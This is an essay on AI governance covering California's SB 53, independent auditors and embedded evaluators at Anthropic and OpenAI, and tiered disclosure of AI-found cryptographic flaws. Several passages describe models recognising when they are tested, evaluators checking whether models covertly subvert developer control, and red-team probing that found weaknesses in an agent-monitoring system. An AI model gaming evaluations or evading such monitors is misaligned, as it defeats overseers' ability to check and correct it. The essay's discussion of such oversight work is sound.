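Some critics think laws like SB 53 produce documents without making anyone safer. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, whereas SB 53 only makes developers disclose their intentions. According to the paper, the vetoed SB 1047 would have done better in several areas because it included mandatory audits, a dedicated regulatory board and bans on deploying some models.

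Singer and colleagues reply that SB 53 is a first step, meant to generate evidence for later policies. California's November recommendations fit this description, since they would replace companies' own standards with the state's and add independent testing at every stage. But the best-known incident behind the recommendations, the attack on Hugging Face, became public because OpenAI announced it, so SB 53 did little to produce that evidence.

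Published promises can still be useful after something goes wrong. The complaint against OpenAI accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. To make such a case, a prosecutor needs a record of what the company said it would do. A safety framework could become the main exhibit even if nobody read it when it was published. Knowing this, the company's lawyers may make the next framework vaguer, unless the state sets a minimum level of detail.

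Another objection is that these laws protect large companies from competition, because a company with billions in revenue can afford a compliance department and a start-up can't. SB 53 largely avoids this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. OpenAI also originally opposed the law, which suggests it didn't expect to benefit. But a small company exempt from those duties could still train a dangerous model. The law's preamble acknowledges this, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now wants to lower the threshold for the companies it covers.

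The objection is stronger against a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that critics of SB 1047 called that bill's shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, and the legislature left it out of SB 53. No developer can shut down other people's copies of an open-weight model. If California adopts its November recommendation without an exception for these copies, the rule would favour companies that keep their models closed. With an exception, the state would be unable to shut down some of the models it might be most worried about.

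Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and the Legislature an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. These reports should provide more evidence about the current law. If the state is right that the attack on Hugging Face didn't qualify, and if OpenAI didn't report it voluntarily, the first report will omit it.

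## What do auditors need beyond published reports?

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The evaluator METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

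In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold the company had set as an early warning. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate for these models was to that threshold.

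Most people who receive a disclosure can't check it. A hospital can test a triage model on its own patients, but it can't find out whether the developer left a test with embarrassing results out of its report. California's Office of Emergency Services has no power to inspect a model. An auditor can check disclosures for all of them. It can also look for problems itself, which matters because developers have little incentive to search for some kinds of misuse.

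The triage example gives a rough idea of what this is worth. An honest but imperfect warning from the developer was worth 9.9 units to the hospital. If the developer suppresses half of its warnings at random, the hospital gets half as many correct warnings and half as many false alarms, so the value falls to 4.95 units. An auditor who made sure every warning went out would restore the other 4.95. That might not justify the price of an audit for one hospital, but the same audit would be worth a total of 2,475 units across 500 such hospitals.

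### Five levels of access

What an auditor can confirm depends on what the developer lets it see.

| Access | What it can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The developer published what it promised to, and its statements agree with each other | The test results are accurate and complete |
| Queries to the finished model | The model fails in a particular way | The model has no other failures |
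| The model without its safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
| Weights and internal records | What the training rewarded; which tests the company ran and what they found | The records are complete, and staff follow the written procedures |
| Presence inside the company | Monitoring works on the live systems, and staff know how to respond to an alarm | How the model behaves at a customer's site |

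*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) made the early case that auditors need to do more than query a model. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. If the auditor tries 10,000 prompts and the model handles them all safely, the failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. But that estimate doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying unusual prompts until one works.

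*White-box* access includes the weights and the calculations the model performs with them. Auditors can then compute which small changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune the model briefly to see whether a dangerous ability that seemed to be missing comes back. Casper and colleagues added *outside-the-box* access, which covers the code, training data, documentation and results of the company's own tests. They also argued that auditors should disclose what access they had, because finding no problems is much weaker evidence when an auditor could only send queries.

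When a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, an auditor can't tell whether it lacks the relevant information or its safeguards are blocking the answer. Testing a version without safeguards helps auditors distinguish the two, which matters if someone steals the weights or finds a jailbreak. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) lists METR and SecureBio among the organisations that have tested such versions.

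The case for access has changed since 2024, partly because models have become better at recognising when someone is testing them. This *evaluation awareness* makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists it as one of three limits on testing the finished model. The second is that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. The third is that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

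Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, therefore recommend *embedded assessments*, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Banks, nuclear plants and meat processors already have inspectors on site. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR's *Updates* page describes a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, in which employees of METR and Redwood Research, one from each, also found new weaknesses. Nobody could have found these by sending prompts to a finished model, because the monitoring system is separate from it.

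Evaluators can work in a company's office and still lack access that outside testers normally have. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

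### METR at Anthropic, and four organisations at OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. They have carried this out differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Who | METR, with six staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Employee-like access for risk assessments | A separate scope and set of permissions for each organisation |
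| Right to publish | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, with limits on some subjects |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information |
| Payment | None to METR, but free use of models | None to METR or Transluce; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, devices and workspace |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some safety-relevant information because it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot block those conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company supplies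 METR's team with equipment and workspace. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic's lack of a veto is new. In October METR also published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August risk report. METR had agreed to that work before the announcement, on terms that let Anthropic stop publication or remove any passage, though Anthropic removed nothing.

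A great deal was removed from a more ambitious study that METR published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

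METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for the conclusions. Companies will have good reasons to withhold more of an auditor's evidence when the auditor has deeper access.

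OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a programme with more organisations, each looking at less. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
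- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. It has also preliminarily agreed to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. This work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it gives a regulator little independent evidence.

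The nonprofit Transluce published the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, from early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff can read the models' unedited reasoning and many past transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves which staff may come. Transluce says this is not employee-like access.

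Transluce will also see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. This is a serious gap because outsiders have few other ways to learn about such models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them.

When OpenAI set out its principles for assessors in September, it also asked for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay makes sense for a hole in a monitoring system, which an attacker or even a model might exploit, but a delay without a deadline would have much the same effect as a veto.

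Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls well short of the September promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more staff.

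Anthropic's arrangement is stronger on access and publication. OpenAI's involves four organisations, which are less likely than one to miss a problem. Apollo was also allowed to explain publicly what it couldn't examine, which is the kind of disclosure that Casper and colleagues asked for in 2024.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can tell an auditor about problems it didn't know to ask about. A dispute in October 2026 made the risks of these conversations clearer.

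The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

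The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. In OpenAI's account, informal contact with an evaluator can leak confidential information, while in the researchers' account, staff can lose their jobs over conversations they thought the company wanted. Either way, other employees have reason to say less to evaluators until they know exactly what is allowed. California's SB 53 may not reassure them, since its whistleblower protections don't cover reports to an outside evaluator.

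OpenAI's November agreements set restrictive rules for Apollo's contact with employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These rules protect OpenAI against publication of an employee's mistaken remark, but they also mean that an employee can't raise a problem with Apollo discreetly.

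### What three states require

The arrangements at both companies are voluntary, but three states passed laws on audits in 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises the laws.

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's requirements for a safety framework. It also has rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. As under SB 53, a company largely writes its own framework, so an auditor could accurately certify that the company had kept its commitments even if they were very modest.

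California passed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. A register could keep out incompetent firms, but who has to register depends on what counts as an audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement, says METR had not intended to claim to have audited anything. If AB 1405 covers METR's current work, METR would have to register to continue it in California.

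Virginia's HB 797 only directs a state commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend legislation, which could come before lawmakers in early 2027. So of the three states, only Illinois requires developers to be audited. In the EU, signatories to the Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models.

### Independence, security and skill

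The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check company accounts, and argues that these firms stay honest because one fraud can destroy them. It cites Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts and collapsed. But Andersen had that same incentive and approved the accounts anyway, so the example also shows why people worry about auditors whose clients choose and pay them.

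METR and Transluce deal with this partly by refusing payment. METR is funded mainly by donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still uses a significant amount of free computing from AI companies, and a developer can withhold access from an evaluator it dislikes even if it has never paid that evaluator. The Illinois law does not fully solve this problem, because the developer still hires the auditor. If a state assigned auditors to companies, developers could no longer choose their own.

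In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, proposes instead that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. This is a good remedy where the evidence is public, but it offers much less protection in a case like METR's November study of Anthropic, where the company redacted most of what mattered.

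Auditors can also leak secrets or attract thieves. In an account of its own security, METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its paid access to public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

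Working on site reduces the risk of theft, because evaluators can use the developer's equipment and leave the data there, but it also exposes them to secrets unrelated to their task. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting what evaluators can take away and making them wait before working for a competitor.

A shortage of skilled people is harder to fix. METR is supplying evaluators to both Anthropic and OpenAI, and six people can examine only a small part of what a leading developer does. Donations and new entrants should help. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, which has far more staff than any nonprofit evaluator. But Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify. AI evaluators don't yet have established rules to check claims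 against, as accountants do. For now, she would rather have evaluators investigate open questions than certify that a company is safe.

### Following a harm along the supply chain

Even a perfect audit of a developer can miss harms that arise when other companies build on its model. Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* describes a hypothetical mental health chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. An open-weight model then writes a therapeutic reply, and somebody files a formal report. Ordinary stress has become a workplace case, although each component may have done what its maker intended.

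An audit of the open-weight model would find nothing wrong, since the model responded sensibly to its input. An audit of the whole chatbot from outside would reveal the overreaction but not which component caused it. Neumann and Singh compare such systems to a blended soup that tastes off, where it can be hard to tell which ingredient is to blame, or whether the combination is. Publishing the model's weights doesn't solve this, because the database and the crisis service can remain closed.

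They propose auditing how components interact, as well as auditing models. Such audits need records from every organisation involved, because each usually sees only its own part. The audit of the municipal hiring tool took this approach and covered the human assessors as well as the models. For Vanderbilt's assistant, an auditor would need OpenAI's test results, the protocols that the hospital's software adds to each question, and the times at which nurses opened the messages. The Illinois law would give the auditor access to OpenAI, but the hospital would have to agree to share the rest.

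## Why do the defenders of shared systems need early warning?

The maker of a web browser may need to know what an AI model can do even if nobody at the company uses it. Browsers encrypt people's connections to their banks, and an attacker who uses a model to find a weakness in that encryption could read or forge the messages. The people who write browsers, run banks' servers and set encryption standards would have to repair the weakness, because neither the model's developer nor an auditor in its offices can. Similarly, only the maintainers of an operating system can fix a flaw in it, and only the companies that make DNA to order can improve how they check for dangerous orders.

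A developer can keep its own model away from attackers, but this doesn't help for long if another developer's model will soon find the same weakness. Defenders can use the time before that happens, provided somebody tells them about the weakness.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Secure connections on the internet have long depended on two methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. They let two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key, and let a website prove its identity with a digital signature. Both rely on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. A large enough quantum computer could reverse them, so the US standards agency NIST has published *post-quantum* standards that use different mathematics. Organisations were already moving to these standards, though slowly. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive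 order of June 2026 set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and gave US agencies until 2035 to finish.

Then researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, Anthropic had paused its cryptography research by October at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's communications and breaks other countries' codes. If so, the agency probably knew about the weaknesses at least a month before the public did.

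On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They named neither the companies nor the algorithms. The NSA also published guidance for operators of classified and military networks. As Matishak and Martin describe it, operators should:

- find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved, including some that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies;
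- move to the post-quantum standards;
- use larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap on systems they can't yet upgrade.

The guidance did not say that anyone had broken the methods on the list. The same day, eight technology companies backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which is two sentences long and does not mention the discoveries.

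Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, in which the two companies confirmed that the discoveries were theirs.

| What they disclosed on 5 December | What they left out |
|---|---|
| The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed | Which algorithms have them |
| Researchers at each company found them separately, with unreleased models | The methods, and exactly when each company made its discovery |
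| The findings are not an immediate threat to the public | Whether an attack needs a quantum computer, and what it would cost |
| The post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses | Which other organisations know the details |
| Both companies will convert their own systems by mid-2027, instead of several years from now | Which of their systems are most exposed |

The two companies also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they pointed out that American companies are not the only ones doing AI research. Since these two made such discoveries separately, a third could too.

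They disclosed a finding they had made with a model, not a description of the model. Once a bank knew which algorithm was weak, it would know what to replace, even if a human mathematician had found the weakness. It could not have learned this from a system card reporting a high score on mathematical tests. The case is therefore good evidence that developers should pass on dangerous findings, but weak evidence that they should publish more about their models in general.

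Facts about the models would also help defenders estimate how long they have before others can find the same weaknesses. If a model found them in a week with little human help, other developers could soon repeat the result, but defenders probably have longer if it took specialists months of work. The companies withheld their methods and timelines, which made it harder for attackers to follow them but also left defenders unable to make this estimate.

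### How urgent was it?

Official descriptions of the threat were hard to reconcile. In a notice that Tsai (2026) reproduces in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA called the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, a "significant threat" and told operators to speed up immediately. But the NSA and the other two agencies wrote in their joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

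Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels, also saw no immediate threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery was new and valid. But he expected exploitation to remain a matter for national security agencies, not criminals. The centre kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

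These statements may all be true, because urgency depends on how long a secret has to last. A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca makes this more precise. Suppose that information has to stay secret for *x* years, that switching to new encryption takes *y* years, and that attackers will be able to break the old encryption in *z* years. Some secrets are then at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Defenders need early warning because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this collection. Suppose switching to new encryption takes three years and a working attack is ten years away. A military plan that must stay secret for 25 years is at risk, because a plan sent just before the switch is finished must stay secret until 28 years from now, but a one-time banking code that expires in a minute is not. An attacker has to forge a signature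 while computers still accept the old method, so signatures are at risk if the switch takes longer than the attack takes to arrive.

However, nobody gave the public an estimate of *z*, so readers had only officials' qualitative descriptions to choose between. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

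Investors reacted sooner than most operators could. The price of bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures to establish who owns which coins, fell dramatically. Within hours of the warning, the owners of four wallets that had been inactive since bitcoin's first year moved 50 bitcoins from each to a more secure type of address. That was a sensible precaution, but holders can't replace the signature method that the whole network uses.

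### The people nobody briefed

Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had received a briefing. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the matter was urgent and that people should assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda maintains the cryptography library of the Go programming language, which many internet services use. Valsorda apparently had to work from the public guidance, and inferred from the NSA's list of methods to remove that the problem was probably with 256-bit elliptic curves and that RSA might be acceptable for a while.

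A hospital that followed Prince's advice would have had much more to replace than one that followed Valsorda's. Suppose, for illustration, that the first hospital has 1,000 systems, 400 of which use the weak method, and can convert 20 a week. If it knows which 400 to convert, it will finish them in 20 weeks. If it doesn't know and converts systems in random order, it will have converted only about 160 of the 400 by then, leaving 240 exposed. Any organisation that can't convert everything at once has this problem.

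The security researcher Christopher Soghoian gives other examples of the confusion in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). He reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than other people do. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, named no algorithms in its statement of 3 December, and when it expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards, it seemed to refer to a different piece of research.

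That research, a set of papers on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, shows another way to disclose a finding. Anthropic shared the results with outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them on 30 November. The cryptographers read the papers and judged them interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Publication was much safer in that case because the results did not endanger systems that people rely on today. It also let people assess how serious the results were instead of guessing.

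Soghoian worries mainly that vague warnings lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems out of service. A vague warning can therefore do harm even if no attacker ever uses the weakness. Officials had a reason to be vague, since naming the algorithm would have told attackers where to look, but it is unclear how much protection the vagueness gave.

Withholding which algorithm was affected may not have protected much, because attackers can make the same inferences as Valsorda. Defenders' repairs also reveal information. According to the security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), Google's Chrome browser will, on 15 March 2027, stop trusting P-256 keys from the organisations that certify websites. A skilled attacker could draw conclusions from that date, while an overworked hospital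 technician might never hear of it. Withholding the methods still made sense, because knowing which algorithm to examine is far from knowing how to break it.

### How researchers disclosed gaps in DNA screening

A case from biology went more smoothly. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer's sequence could help make something dangerous, such as a toxin. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), a study in *Science* led by researchers at Microsoft, found that AI tools for designing proteins had opened gaps in this screening. Nobody could have closed the gaps by withdrawing the tools, because they were open-source.

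The researchers told the DNA companies and the makers of the screening software about the weakness in confidence, and worked with them on a fix. The companies put it into use before the study came out in October 2025. The fix greatly improved detection but did not catch everything.

The researchers sorted their data and code by how dangerous it could be, withheld the sensitive parts from publication, and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit. Scientists who want access must explain who they are and what they plan to do, and experts review each request. Other researchers can therefore check the work, but the sensitive parts aren't open for anyone to download.

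This approach suited DNA screening because only a few organisations make the software, and they could repair it with an update. But cryptography is in billions of phones, servers and bank cards. Too many people defend it to keep a secret while they make repairs, so warning all of them would in effect warn everyone. Even in DNA screening, the repair does nothing about manufacturers that don't screen orders.

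### Tiered disclosure, step by step

The DNA researchers borrowed from *coordinated disclosure*, the usual way to handle software flaws. Somebody who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline, after which they will publish it. Without the deadline, the maker could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and might never fix it.

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install the update. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. In 2025 the team also began announcing the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Users then know that an update is coming, while attackers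 learn little about the flaw.

Finders keep the first group small because every recipient could leak. If each independently has a 1% chance of leaking the details before the repair is ready, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients and 63% with 100. It therefore makes sense to first tell those whose repair protects the most users, such as a browser maker, and to tell a single hospital only when there is a repair for it to install.

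Adapted to the findings of AI developers, the order could look roughly like this:

| Who learns | What they learn | Software flaw | Cryptographic weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who can design a repair | Full technical details | At once, with a deadline of about 90 days | At once; they check that the replacement standards are sound |
| Large operators and maintainers of common libraries | The repair, and enough detail to test it | Shortly before the public | Some weeks before the public, because they have more to replace |
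| Everyone who must install the repair | What to replace, with what, and by when | When the repair is ready | By a fixed date, even if the switch will take years |
| Independent researchers | The method | About 30 days after the repair | Vetted reviewers early; others once the most important systems have switched |

The fixed date is the hardest part to apply to cryptography. A 90-day deadline works when somebody can write a repair in that time and most users will install it soon afterwards. Replacing encryption takes years, and publishing the attack method halfway through would expose everyone who hadn't finished. But keeping it secret indefinitely would leave operators unsure what to prioritise. As a reasonable compromise, the government could commit to naming the affected algorithms by a certain date and publish the method much later. Operators could act on the names alone because the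 replacement standards already exist.

### Giving defenders the model

A developer can also give defenders early access to the model itself, so they can find weaknesses nobody has reported to them. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which Mozilla used to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. For software, early access can work better than a list of flaws because the maintainers know their own code and can test the repair with the same model.

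Early access is most valuable if the repairs take less time than attackers need to get a comparable model. A browser update takes days or weeks, but cryptographic repairs may take too long. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, anyone might be able to run a model like those that found the weaknesses between May 2027 and October 2028. These dates are rough because the estimate concerned other models and tasks, but even the later one is more than two years before Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems.

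The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI are adding make defenders' access to the models more important. A model that refuses to attack widely used cryptography will refuse both criminals and the maintainer of a cryptography library, but a developer can verify the maintainer's identity and offer a version with fewer restrictions. The developer then decides who counts as a defender, and a large company with a security department will qualify more easily than a volunteer who maintains an important library.

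Finding flaws also helps only if maintainers have time to fix them. Mozilla has paid engineers, but Soghoian notes that encryption depends on volunteers and underfunded labs. Receiving 271 accurate reports might burden a volunteer more than it helps, unless the reports come with money or other support.

### Who decides whom to tell?

Whoever controls the list of recipients has considerable power. Companies on the list can start repairs before their competitors, and anyone who knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before 2 December could have sold bitcoin first. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing their access if they speak publicly. This makes it hard for them to correct a misleading official statement.

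Letting a company choose whom to warn has gone badly before. In 2017 researchers told Intel about Meltdown and Spectre, two serious flaws in computer processors. Intel informed some large customers but not the US government's cybersecurity agency, which learned of the flaws when the public did, in January 2018. Many smaller cloud providers were also unprepared. The news came out several days earlier than planned because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and worked out that they were repairs.

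Anthropic and OpenAI avoided Intel's mistake by going to the government promptly. The government can warn the people who run military networks, bring competing companies together and judge how close other countries might be to the same discovery. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was right for the government to decide "who sees what when" in this area. But the NSA also breaks codes. A weakness that endangers American banks may be useful against foreign governments, so the agency has a reason to keep it secret for longer than the banks would like. The US has a formal procedure for weighing these interests, but Soghoian considers it lopsided.

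The NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings and require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, according to the Reuters report. Reuters also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the agency's request. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has disputed accounts of a requested pause, so it isn't clear how far the companies were acting on its instructions.

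Giving the NSA a first look at findings would help defenders if it led quickly to a warning, but would hurt them if the agency could withhold a finding indefinitely. A long pause in research would be harder to justify. Critics doubt that it could work, and *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one objection in its headline, that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Anthropic and OpenAI argue that trust in cryptography comes from its surviving repeated attempts to break it. This applies especially to the post-quantum standards. If the whole internet is about to move to them in a hurry, defenders should want the strongest available models to attack them first.

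Soghoian proposes that officials brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST speak for the government instead of the NSA. NIST has no codebreaking mission, so operators would have less reason to suspect its advice. Telling NIST at the same time as the NSA would also give the full details to at least one agency with no interest in keeping the weakness open.

### Preparing before anyone knows the weakness

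Early warning helps most when defenders have prepared for threats they can't yet identify. Bernardi and colleagues use *resilience* to mean a society's capacity to adapt to advanced AI by repeatedly noticing risks, choosing responses and carrying them out as the technology changes. In cryptography, part of this is *crypto-agility*, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA wants operators to build crypto-agility into their systems.

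Earlier preparation has already proved useful. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Engineers introduced it to protect against quantum computers, but it should also help against the weaknesses that AI found. People who use reputable services and devices with automatic updates will get further protection without reading an advisory. Replacing the certificates that prove a website's identity is taking longer. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, hopes to offer quantum-resistant ones from February 2027.

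The NSA warned that organisations that keep buying equipment whose encryption can't be changed may later have to replace it at high cost. A hospital choosing a scanner this winter can ask the manufacturer whether a software update could replace the scanner's encryption, without knowing which algorithm is weak.

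## What do affected people need to know?

The patients whose images pass through that scanner can't choose its encryption, so the hospital has to protect them. The experts in the Delphi study likewise assigned affected people little responsibility for most AI risks, though they considered this group among the most vulnerable. But affected people can sometimes act for themselves, and what they need to know depends on how the AI reaches them.

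*Users* operate the system themselves, like a patient who asks ChatGPT about a rash. *People subject to a decision* have someone else use AI to help make a decision about them, like the candidates that the municipal hiring tool would rank. *Bystanders* have no link to the developer but are harmed by its system, like the owner of a website that an AI agent breaks into.

Users are the affected people best able to avoid harm, because they can stop using the system or use it for fewer tasks. They could benefit from the triage study of ChatGPT Health without reading it if typing in their symptoms brought up a one-sentence warning that the tool often underestimates how urgent emergencies are.

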